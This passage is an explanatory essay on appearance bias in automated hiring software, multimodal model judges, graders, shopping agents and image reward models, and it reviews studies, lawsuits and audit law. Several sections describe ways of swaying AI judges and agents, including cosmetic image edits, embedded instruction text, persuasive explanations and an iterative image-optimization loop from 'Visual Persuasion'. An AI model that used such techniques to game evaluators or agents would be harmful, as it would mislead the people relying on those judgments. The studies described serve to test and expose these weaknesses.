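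The size of the shift is therefore better evidence than the label. If a picture is irrelevant to the question, a model that adds 2.57 points for it makes a larger error than one that adds 1.66, whatever explanations they give.

Applicants could also exploit these preferences. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) has a model act as a recruiter and choose which of two candidates to hire from their pictures. The model then suggests what would have made the rejected candidate more competitive, focusing on clothing, accessories and setting. An image editor can use these suggestions to improve the next picture, as long as it keeps the person's identity the same. An applicant who knew which model an employer used could improve their own picture the same way.

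### A bookshelf and a pair of glasses

Video-interview companies sold automated judgments of applicants before chatbots could process images. One of them, the Munich start-up Retorio, analysed voice, speech, gestures and facial expressions to score applicants on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested the product in 2021 with several hundred video clips. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, using the same words and manner each time. The team also recorded a diverse group of other people and digitally altered those videos. They intended each comparison to change only one thing.

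Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* summarises tests of software that scores job applicants' personalities from video. The software rated an actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated an Asian applicant as more conscientious and less neurotic when a bookshelf or a picture was on the wall behind him. Darkening a Black woman's video made the software rate her as less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the company behind the software said it analysed voices.

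The digitally altered clips are the stronger evidence because adding a bookshelf to a finished recording doesn't change how the applicant speaks or moves. An actress who performs again for each version can't repeat her speech and movements exactly.

Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That may be true, but employers buy these products partly to avoid the biases of those interviews. Retorio also says that its results include only factors within the applicant's control. An applicant can move a bookshelf, but may need glasses to see and may wear a headscarf for religious reasons.

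The test shows that a product on the market reacted to incidental cues in 2021, which is some reason to suspect it would also have reacted to attractiveness. But the test didn't compare attractive and plain people, and it measured personality scores rather than job offers.

The American company HireVue abandoned this kind of analysis. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, *In re HireVue*, accusing the company of evaluating applicants "based upon their appearance" with a secret algorithm. In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. It said language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue had also acknowledged the public outcry. If HireVue's explanation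 is right, it lost little accuracy by ignoring applicants' faces.

On the same day, HireVue published an outside audit that concluded its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined only one assessment, for early-career applicants. HireVue had already removed visual analysis from new assessments, so the audit is weak evidence about the older versions that analyzed faces.

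### Personality from applicants' faces

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), the economists Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits of 96,000 business school graduates from their photographs. The estimates helped predict the graduates' pay, seniority and career progress, adding about as much predictive power as grades and test scores. The economists suggested that the estimates might be harder to manipulate than a personality questionnaire, but warned that using them in hiring raises ethical concerns about discrimination and autonomy.

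Employers already favour some faces, so a score can predict salary by detecting what employers reward. Predicting pay therefore doesn't prove that the software measures personality. Adjusting for attractiveness would remove only part of this problem, since a photograph also contains information about age, grooming and wealth. If an employer used the score to hire, applicants whom earlier employers had undervalued for their faces would be disadvantaged again.

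The claim that photographs are hard to manipulate also looks weak. In Bayerischer Rundfunk's test, a bookshelf in the background changed applicants' personality assessments, and anyone can edit a headshot in seconds.

In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) studied the marketing of Retorio, HireVue and myInterview. They argued that such tools link certain words to certain faces and voices according to what employers want, and so help to create the "ideal candidate" they claim to find. They said the tools don't discover a candidate's character, and placed them in a long history of sorting people into types by how they look.

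Drage and Mackereth also reject the claim that a company can make a tool neutral by removing race and gender, because these affect how people speak, dress and present themselves, and how others see them. The same objection would apply to attractiveness, which an engineer can't delete from a video as a separate item. But they analysed promotional material and didn't test any software, so their paper gives no estimate of how large the errors are.

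### What the complaints cover

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* gives an estimate that 90 per cent of employers use some automated system to prioritise, rank or reject applicants. Many of these systems may never process a photograph. Applicants can't see how the software weighs their applications, so someone rejected because of their face would have almost no way of knowing.

The main recent complaints concern other grounds:

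- **Workday.** Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he says its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. A federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June.
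- **Intuit and HireVue.** The American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint for D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. ACLU (2025) alleges discrimination by disability and race. HR Dive reports the claim that HireVue's video interview platform performs worse for deaf and non-white speakers.
- **Criteria.** In October 2026 the same organisation asked California to investigate Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. ACLU (2026) argues that it resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out autistic people. The faces in this test belong to other people, so the applicant's own looks don't come into it.

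None of these cases is about attractiveness, and none shows whether a hiring system in use favors attractive applicants. There is no evidence on how many employers let a model process applicants' faces, how much the faces change its rankings in real hiring, or how often a changed ranking changes who gets the job.

Economists have a good method for answering the last two questions, which is to send employers fictitious résumés and compare the callbacks. Florencia López Bóo, Martín Rossi and Sergio Urzúa sent 2,540 résumés to employers in Buenos Aires, and applicants with attractive photographs got 36 per cent more callbacks than those with unattractive ones. In Israel, Bradley Ruffle and Ze'ev Shtudiner sent 5,312 résumés and found that attractive photographs helped men but not women, who did best with no photograph. Both experiments measured the decisions of human recruiters. Researchers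 could repeat them with employers that use multimodal screening, if those employers disclosed that they use it.

### Appearance in discrimination law

Whether a preference for attractive applicants is illegal depends on where they apply. France has banned employment discrimination by physical appearance since 2001. American federal law bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information, but not by looks. A few American places go further. Washington, D.C. protects "personal appearance", Madison in Wisconsin protects physical appearance, and Santa Cruz in California protects physical characteristics. Michigan and New York City protect height and weight.

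Elsewhere in the United States, a rejected applicant usually has to connect their appearance to a protected ground. For example, a tool that marks applicants down for wrinkles may discriminate by age, and one that marks them down for a facial scar may discriminate by disability, but an applicant marked down only for being plain has no such argument.

New York City also requires bias audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on automated tools to screen candidates need an independent audit from the past year. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

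impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require tests for age, disability or looks.

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intends it. This is only a rule of thumb, since a small employer can fall below 0.80 by chance, and a ratio of 0.85 across a million applicants could still affect thousands of people.

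Many employers don't appear to publish the audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used tools that the law covers, and each employer can decide for itself whether its tool relies on automation heavily enough for the law to apply.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that screens or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Providers of such software will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus move the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. A separate ban on using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. Personality isn't an emotion, so software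 that rates an applicant's conscientiousness from a video could fall outside the ban.

### How an audit can miss lookism

*Lookism* (2024) calls discrimination by looks "the overlooked bias in computer vision". An audit by race and sex can miss it completely. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people, 250 in each of four groups, apply for 100 places. The table shows how many people each of two biased judges selects from each group.

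| Group | Judge that favours attractive people | Judge that favours attractive men and plain women |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive men | 40 | 40 |
| Plain men | 10 | 10 |
| Attractive women | 40 | 10 |
| Plain women | 10 | 40 |

Both judges select 50 men and 50 women, so the impact ratio by sex is 1.00. The judge that favours attractive people selects only a quarter as many plain applicants as attractive ones. The other judge selects 50 attractive and 50 plain people, so an auditor who compared applicants by looks would also miss its bias unless they examined men and women separately. This pattern is plausible, since some older experiments found that good looks helped men and hurt women who applied for managerial jobs.

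An audit by race or sex will detect an attractiveness bias only if the model rates one group as more attractive than another. If a model favors smooth skin, for instance, the bias should show up in a comparison of age groups, which New York's law doesn't require.

Retorio's published safeguards also don't mention attractiveness. The company says it checks its estimates for bias by ethnicity, age, gender, religion and culture. A model could pass all five checks and still give better scores to attractive people within every group.

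To test for attractiveness bias in an ordinary audit, somebody would have to rate every applicant's looks, which applicants would reasonably resent. An auditor can avoid this by submitting the same application twice, with two invented faces that differ only in attractiveness.

### Whether lookism is the same kind of wrong

The law professor Deborah Rhode argued in *The Beauty Bias* (2010) that governments should prohibit discrimination by appearance. One argument for treating it like racism or sexism is that, as with race and sex, people don't choose their bone structure, it has no bearing on most jobs, and its effects can follow them from school to the courtroom. People also largely agree about who is attractive, so the same individuals repeatedly lose out.

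Opponents reply that plain people have never been a group in the way that women or Black Americans have. No state denied them the vote or made them live in separate districts. Attractiveness is also a matter of degree, so a judge might have to decide whether a plaintiff was unattractive enough to have a case. Few people identify as plain or would want to say so in court.

The disagreement partly depends on why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong because it makes people worse off for something irrelevant to the job, lookism seems to be the same kind of wrong as racism, though often a smaller one. If it is wrong because it keeps down a group with a history of oppression, lookism is different. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen takes discrimination to involve socially salient groups, meaning groups whose perceived membership affects how people treat one another in many parts of life.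 Eye colour wouldn't normally qualify, but attractiveness arguably does because it affects friendships, grades and prison sentences, even though unattractive people don't think of themselves as a community.

Another objection is that looks can be relevant. Customers may buy more from an attractive salesperson, so an employer who hires one is only responding to demand. But American courts generally don't let employers use customers' racial preferences as an excuse, and anyone who accepts that needs to explain why a preference for attractive people deserves more respect. One possible answer is that catering to a taste for beauty, unlike catering to racism, doesn't express contempt for anyone. That may make lookism less insulting, but applicants still lose jobs because of it.

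Automated hiring weakens the objection that courts can't handle claims of attractiveness discrimination. An expert can rerun a model thousands of times with different faces, which is impossible with a human interview, and can find out whether it favours attractive people without anyone having to rank the plaintiff's looks. Automation may also make the harm worse. An applicant whom one recruiter finds plain can try another company, but if both companies use the same model, its preference will count against her at both.

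## Scoring pictures, documents and products by how they look

Multimodal models also score things that people make or sell, such as generated pictures, exam answers and product listings. Appearance could sway these scores too. For example, a model might rate a picture as more accurate because it has a flattering filter, or mark down a correct exam answer because the page is untidy.

### A beauty filter, more light and a black border

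In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether cosmetic changes affect how closely a judge thinks a picture matches its instruction. Their benchmark, FRAME, has 500 instruction-picture pairs, split equally between people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get bad matches as well as good ones, they changed some details in the instructions before sending them to the image generator DALL-E 3. An instruction that asks for three flamingos in a meadow might be paired with a picture of four flamingos in a rainforest. Human annotators' scores for the matches ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged 2.57.

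Eight model judges then scored the original pictures and altered copies. The table gives the average change in points for the five judges with full published results. The beauty filter applies only to the 100 pictures of people, and the other columns average all five kinds of picture.

| Judge | Beauty filter | More brightness | Altered mid-tones | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
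| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.13 |

The beauty filter also changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini by −0.01, LLaVA-NeXT by +0.07 and LLaVA-OneVision by −0.15. Four of the eight judges therefore scored filtered people higher and four scored them lower, and the average change is almost exactly zero. The largest increase is 0.07 points, although Hwang and colleagues see a marked preference for filtered faces in most of the open models. If the change for a single picture has a standard deviation of one point, the average over 100 pictures has a standard error of 0.1, so chance could explain nearly all of these shifts.

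This is compatible with the large effects Gulati and colleagues found with a beauty filter. They asked whether a person looked confident or professional, whereas these judges had to check whether a picture showed, say, the right number of people doing the right thing. Faces may also have been small in many of the pictures.

The effects of brightness, tone and borders are more consistent. Across five judges, five kinds of picture and three changes, the average score rose in 68 of 75 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one. GPT-4o accounts for four of the six falls, including a drop of 6.1 per cent for pictures of people with a black border. Many pictures started with very low scores, so percentages can make small effects look large. A border raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores for indoor scenes by 17.1 per cent, or only 0.23 points.

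Writing text on a picture often had a stronger effect, especially when the text was the full instruction.

Hwang and colleagues also generated a second picture for each instruction and had GPT-4.1-mini compare it with the original in both orders. In four of the five kinds of picture, the originals won more often than the new ones only after the researchers altered the originals. The paper describes this alteration inconsistently, in one place as the instruction written on the picture and in another as whichever change had raised scores most, which for this judge was usually the black border. Neither is the beauty filter, so the result isn't evidence that judges prefer prettier people when comparing pictures in pairs.

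Some of these increases may be justified. Brightening a dark picture can reveal an object that the instruction requires, and the judge should then raise its score. Hwang and colleagues didn't check whether their changes affected the score a picture deserved.

### The same changes with newer judges

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) examines multimodal models that score edited photographs. Each model sees the original, the requested edit and the result, and gives marks from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, for the quality of the edit and for preserving everything else. The researchers made small changes to the results and had people and other models check samples to confirm that the requested edit was still intact.

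The table shows the average change across five judges: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-plus and VIEScore, an older scoring method that uses GPT-4o. The aesthetic filter adds contrast, warmth and sharpness.

| Change to the picture | Following the instruction | Quality of the edit | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic filter | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 20% more colour saturation | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
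| 20% more brightness | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Black border | −0.16 | −0.30 | −0.59 |
| Small unrelated sticker | −0.83 | −1.09 | −1.16 |

The aesthetic filter raised every judge's marks for following the instruction, as a halo effect would. But the increase was less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, and it slightly lowered the marks for quality. When the judges compared two edits side by side, the filter made little difference.

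Brightness and borders mostly lowered scores here, whereas they raised them in FRAME. A border shifted GPT-4o's scores in opposite directions in the two studies, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. The task probably matters more. A judge that is given the original photograph can detect that the border is new, and may reasonably count it as a failure to preserve the picture. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks covered only the requested edit, so some of the lower marks for quality and preservation could be fair. A lower mark for following the instruction is harder to defend, because a border doesn't undo a correct edit.

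The researchers also measured how much each judge's marks vary when the picture hardly changes. Saving a picture again as a high-quality JPEG moved Gemini 3.5 Flash's mark for following the instruction up or down by about 1.75 points on average, while the aesthetic filter moved it by 1.2. FRAME has no such baseline, so its smaller shifts are difficult to interpret. The order of the pictures could matter more than any cosmetic change. Swapping two edits reversed 60.9 per cent of Qwen3.5's verdicts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the researchers repeated the comparison without swapping them.

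### When the picture is damaged or missing

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same score when the picture no longer supports it. In MM-JudgeBias, a benchmark of 1,804 samples, Lee and colleagues had 26 models score written answers to questions about images. They then replaced the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture. Neither replacement lets a judge confirm the answer, so a reliable judge should lower its score.

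If y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change, their measure for each answer is:

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

This is the fall as a share of the largest possible fall. An answer that drops from 9 to 5 gets 4/8, or 0.5, and one that drops to 1 gets 1. The measure leaves out answers that already scored 1. These are the averages for some of the models:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
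|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Average of all configurations tested | 0.29 | 0.52 |

When the researchers replaced the question instead of the image, the average was 0.98. The judges almost always detected that an answer didn't fit the question, but many failed to detect that it didn't fit the image.

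The measure counts random falls in score but not random rises, so even a judge unaffected by the missing image will get a result above zero. GPT-4.1 mini's scores have a variance of 0.5 between runs. If the original score is typically about 8 and the variation is roughly normal, chance alone would give a result of about 0.06. Its actual result of 0.05 is what we'd expect if the missing image had no effect on its scores.

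One objection is that a black image makes the question impossible to judge, and the models had no option to abstain. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole test on three judges with that option. The judges abstained on 7 to 26 per cent of the samples. When they did give a score, they penalised missing images or questions even less than before.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested subtler damage on four stronger judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. For one part of the study, they generated pictures from 750 prompts, then added mistakes such as a shadow that points towards the light or a shop sign that reads "COEFEE". Reviewers separated the edits that deserved a lower score from those that didn't.

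When asked simply for a score, the judges gave 46 to 55 per cent of the damaged pictures exactly the same score as the originals. They also changed their scores for many harmlessly edited pictures. Gemini changed its score for 54 per cent of the damaged pictures and 45 per cent of the harmlessly edited ones, and for the other three judges the two rates differed by 9 to 14 percentage points. A change in one of these scores is therefore weak evidence that a picture has got worse.

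The judges caught more of the damage in pairwise comparisons. When they compared the two pictures on several named criteria, they failed to choose the undamaged one in only 18 to 26 per cent of cases. But when the edit was harmless and a tie would have been correct, they usually picked a winner, and called a tie in only 11 to 19 per cent of cases. They may have been choosing the picture that looked nicer. Khan and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by asking people which of the two pictures was more attractive.

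### Swayed by the picture or ignoring it

A judge that ignores a picture can't be swayed by how it looks, so the black-image results from MM-JudgeBias seem to conflict with those from FRAME, where GPT-4.1-mini was among the judges most affected by brightness and borders. The results probably differ because the two studies gave the picture different roles. In MM-JudgeBias, the judge scores a written answer and the image is evidence, so the judge can rely on whether the answer sounds right. In FRAME, the judge scores the picture itself.

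*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence that judges rely on text when they have it. The study gave 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer. The judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers when there was no explanation, but only 29.7 per cent when an ordinary explanation supported them. Rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent, so the explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept any answer. An explanation borrowed from a different question had the opposite effect, which means that the judges weren't just responding to extra text. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, rejecting slightly more wrong answers when they came with an explanation. But for many judges, a fluent explanation is probably a bigger threat to accuracy than an attractive picture.

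To tell whether a judge overvalues looks, a researcher has to change the content and the appearance of the same picture separately. Huang and colleagues did something close to this when they tested the models they used as checkers. They spoiled 93 edits in two ways, by blurring the edited area and by undoing the edit. GPT-4o-mini flagged 83 of the blurred pictures but only 3 of the undone edits, while Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 91 of the blurred pictures and 88 of the undone edits. GPT-4o-mini was clearly using the picture, but it reacted to the picture's appearance and hardly at all to its content. This result only suggests what overvaluing looks would look like in a judge, because blur isn't the same as ugliness and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model.

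The next step would be to compare how many points a judge takes off for a mistake with how many it adds for a better look. If leaving out one of two hot-air balloons lowers a picture's score by 2 points and a warm filter raises it by 0.1, the filter will rarely change a ranking. If the missing balloon lowers the score by only 0.2, the same filter offsets half of that loss. A small preference for looks therefore does the most harm in a judge that is also bad at detecting mistakes.

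### Handwriting and writing style

Human markers give lower marks for content when the handwriting is messy, even when told to judge only the content, according to research reviewed in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). No published experiment seems to have given model graders identical answers in neat and messy handwriting to test whether they do the same.

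Most research on model graders tests whether they can read the page and agree with teachers. *Evaluating GPT-4 at Grading Handwritten Solutions in Math Exams* (2024) found that GPT-4o misgraded some work partly because it couldn't read it. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) reports that general-purpose models now recognise handwritten exam answers, including crossed-out and cursive ones, with about 98 per cent accuracy. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), marking errors depended more on how well a model could reason about the physics than on how well it could read the script. Handwriting still makes marking harder, as *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) notes, but illegibility is becoming a weaker reason for giving an untidy answer a lower mark.

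Agreement with human markers doesn't settle whether appearance affects a model's marks either. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 model configurations on 485 handwritten undergraduate answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the best model scored 0.727 against the examiner, while pairs of human markers averaged 0.551. But the researchers had fine-tuned that model on marked exam answers. If those marks were lower for untidy work, the model could have learned to mark untidy work down too, which would have raised its agreement with an examiner who did the same.

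The nearest direct test, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026), used only text. Jadhav kept the content of student answers the same and changed the writing style, for example to non-native phrasing. Two language models gave the restyled essays significantly different marks, despite instructions not to, with effects from 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations. Marks for mathematics and programming hardly changed. Mehic found a similar pattern in Sweden, where good looks were associated with higher grades only in non-quantitative courses. A grader's general impression can influence marks more when answers aren't simply right or wrong.

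An effect of 4.25 standard deviations can amount to less than one point, because language models often give similar essays nearly identical marks. If a model's marks have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, the effect is 0.85 points. Some of the difference may also be legitimate, since style is part of what makes an essay good. A change in style may fairly affect a mark for expression, but it should not affect a mark for the quality of the argument.

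A researcher could repeat Landy and Sigall's experiment on a model by attaching photographs of attractive and unattractive authors to the same essay. It isn't clear that anyone has published such a test. The résumé experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest, but all of its applicants were good-looking.

### Charts, slides and web pages

Presentation matters more in a chart, because the design affects what a reader learns from it. *Visualization Biases MLLM's Decision Making in Network Data Tasks* (2025) asked two models whether network diagrams contained a bridge, a single link that holds two parts of the network together. The layout affected the answers far more than the data did. In one layout, the models confidently mistook two links for one. The models were reading charts rather than grading them, but the result suggests that a judge with no preference for how charts look could still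 misread a correct chart and give the report a lower mark for accuracy.

When a judge grades the design itself, the relevant test is whether it agrees with experts. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) found that general-purpose models, including GPT-5, differed widely from experts when rating the quality and aesthetics of charts. A model trained for the task had an average error 23.9 per cent smaller than GPT-5's. A general-purpose judge may therefore be unreliable about design even when it has nothing else to assess.

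There are no good experiments on slides and web pages. *FullFront* (2025) had five people compare 100 real web pages with model-built versions, and warned that people may prefer a clean, generic template to a cluttered page with more useful information. A model judge could easily favor such templates too, but the comparison used human judges and didn't keep the content the same.

Whether a polished slide deserves extra credit depends on what the judge is asked to grade. If the rubric has separate marks for design and accuracy, a researcher can present the same content in a plain and a polished layout and see which marks change. The design mark should rise with the polished layout, but any rise in the accuracy mark is an error, as long as the judge could read both versions. If the rubric has only one overall mark, nobody can tell whether the polished slide got too much credit for its design.

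### Shopping from photographs

Shopping agents are multimodal models that browse and choose products for a user. *Visual Persuasion* tested nine models on choices between products, houses, hotels and job candidates, with 100 starting images for each task. An image editor made each picture more appealing without changing its subject, such as the product itself. The models then chose between pictures of different items, seeing each pair in both orders.

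In one test with new product photographs, the models chose originals in 35.9 per cent of the comparisons that included them. The equivalent figure was 55.9 per cent for versions made with a simple request for a more appealing picture, and 59.2 per cent for versions edited with tips learned from earlier tests. The difference between the two kinds of edit could be chance, but the gap of at least 20 percentage points between edited and original photographs is much too large for that. Typical edits moved the product from a plain background into a furnished room, added warm light or showed somebody using the product.

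In a study with 64 participants, people chose the original products 38.0 per cent of the time and the most heavily optimised versions 60.4 per cent of the time. Across all four tasks, the same optimisation method raised people's choice rate by 37 percentage points and the models' by between 35 and 51. The models therefore seem at least as easy to sway as people, and some are easier.

Some edits changed what was on offer as well as how it looked. The edits to houses added pools and outdoor kitchens and removed power lines, and the edits to hotels added marble tables and velvet armchairs. A traveller can reasonably prefer a hotel with better furniture, but only if the furniture exists. Some product pictures also became more informative, such as those that showed a wallet open instead of closed. The product results still best isolate the effect of appearance, because the item for sale usually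 stayed the same. When the researchers asked people to match the original pictures with the edited ones, a frying pan was the only product that both of the people who tried it failed to match, and the set contained two nearly identical frying pans.

The models in that experiment saw only two pictures and an instruction, with no price or reviews. On a real page, the photograph may count for much less. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let four agents scroll through saved pages from Amazon, eBay, two travel sites and a news site. They changed the appearance of the first item on each page in 48 ways without changing its text or price, and ran each version 50 times.

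Giving the item a coloured background raised the share of runs in which an agent clicked on it by an average of 11.7 percentage points. OpenAI's agent, for example, clicked on the original item in 36.4 per cent of runs and on the same item with an orange background in 49.6 per cent. Making the item larger also increased clicks, while moving it to a sidebar cut the OpenAI agent's rate to 5.5 per cent. Blurring the whole listing, including the text, usually reduced clicks, but blurring only the photograph rarely did.

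These agents seem to have responded to the item because it stood out, which is different from its being attractive. They also seem to have relied on the words once they could read them. Three of the four were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and blurring a photograph is a different test from making it more appealing. Putting the edited product photographs on full shopping pages, with prices and reviews, would show how much of the 20-point advantage remains.

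## How a preference for attractive faces enters reward models and leaderboards

Reward models learn from people's choices between images, so they can learn a preference for attractive faces if the people choosing have one. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Harvey Mannering, Zhiwu Huang and Adam Prügel-Bennett looked for this preference in raters, in a simulated leaderboard and in reward models.

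The researchers first compared two generated faces. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator from 2022, to make an attractive face, then blurred that picture and used GPT-Image-2, from 2026, to unblur it as an unattractive one. The older picture has misshapen irises, odd teeth and overly smooth skin, while the newer one has no obvious flaws. Four reward models scored the older picture higher for the caption "a photo of a face". PickScore gave it 20.52 and the newer one 20.03, and by the preference formula that gap predicts that 62 per cent of people would choose the flawed picture. The researchers picked this single pair as an illustration, so their larger experiments matter more.

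### What developers ask raters to do

Pick-a-Pic's users clicked the image they preferred. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences may include biases, and they noticed that PickScore sometimes favours a more pleasing image over one that follows the prompt better.

Annotators for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) had to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". If one image was better in both aesthetic appeal and fidelity, they had to rank it higher even if the other matched the prompt more closely. They were to give the prompt more weight only when the images were about equally appealing. So if a user asked for a tired nurse, annotators should have ranked a sharp picture of a radiant nurse above a rougher picture of a tired one.

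ImageReward's annotators followed a stricter procedure. They first scored each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, then ranked the images. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores. But Xu and colleagues also included beauty in their instructions, describing an image that deserves the top fidelity score as free of errors and "beautiful and coordinated".

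Newer instructions still mix the two. Ma and colleagues combine visual appeal and technical execution in one criterion, and *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) lists "overall attractiveness" next to realism and image quality. The phrase presumably refers to the picture, but an annotator looking at a portrait may find it hard to separate the picture's attractiveness from the person's.

### The user study

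Mannering and colleagues tested whether the wording of the ranking instruction matters. They recruited 51 people online and kept 47 after removing incomplete responses and people who withdrew consent. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by aesthetic preference, and rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

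Two of the four faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, although participants believed all four were AI-generated. The main test compares only the two real photographs, so badly drawn eyes or teeth can't explain the result.

Each participant's score was the attractiveness rating of the higher-ranked real face minus that of the lower-ranked one, averaged over the 20 sets. If looks did not affect the rankings, these scores should be scattered around zero. They were mostly positive whether people ranked by fidelity or by aesthetic preference, but larger for aesthetic preference, so asking for fidelity seems to reduce the preference for attractive faces without removing it.

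One explanation is that people mistake beauty for realism. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues in which participants briefly saw real faces and guessed which were artificial. The more attractive a face was, the more often participants thought it was real. Someone trying to rank images by realism could therefore put the more attractive face first.

The study rules out generation errors as an explanation, but not every difference in photo quality. None of its photographs were marked as blurry in CelebA-HQ, but attractive celebrities may also have had better lighting or better photographers. Recognition is a less likely explanation, because participants didn't rank familiar faces significantly higher.

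A bigger problem is that participants rated attractiveness after they had ranked the faces. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, liking a man made his appearance seem more appealing. Similarly, ranking a face first may have led a participant to rate it as more attractive. The researchers acknowledge this, and they could check it with their existing data. About nine people saw each of the five collections of images, so the researchers could compare each person's rankings with the others' attractiveness ratings.

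The sample is also small, with about two dozen people given each instruction. That is enough for the main result, which was clear in both groups. The effect of the wording is less certain, because a result with a p-value of 0.028 from groups this small could easily fail to replicate. Participants who took longer tended to show less bias, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### The simulated leaderboard

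LMArena, a popular leaderboard, shows users two images that different generators made from their prompt and asks which they prefer. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a similar contest between two teams, one with the less attractive real face from each set and the other with the more attractive generated face. The average attractiveness rating was 34.1 for the real team and 67.9 for the generated team.

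The attractive generated faces and the plain real ones both started at 1500 Elo points. On average, the generated faces finished at 1562 and the real ones at 1438. This 124-point lead corresponds to winning about two thirds of the comparisons. The lead was 117 points among participants who ranked by fidelity and 131 among those who ranked by aesthetic preference.

The researchers then matched the more attractive real face against the less attractive generated one. The real faces led by only 12 points, winning about 52 per cent of comparisons. Among people who ranked by fidelity, they trailed by 3 points.

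The attractiveness gap was 33.8 points in the first test but only 9.8 in the second, so the second test doesn't exactly reverse the first. The generated faces were more attractive overall, with an average rating of about 61 compared with 49 for the real ones, so even the plainer generated faces weren't very plain. A straight line through the two results gives about 3.1 Elo points for each point of attractiveness and puts the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when both teams are equally attractive. Two results are a weak basis for a line, but the researchers also repeated the simulation with different attractiveness gaps, and the Elo ratings generally rose with the gap.

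The published ratings have a standard error of 0.6 points, but this covers only the variation between 10,000 simulations of the same choices, not the uncertainty from having only 47 participants. A standard error of 0.6 over that many simulations implies that a team's final rating has a standard deviation of about 60 points from one simulation to the next. The two ratings always add up to 3000, so the lead has a standard deviation of about 120 points. In a single simulation, the order of the comparisons could have doubled the lead or wiped it out.

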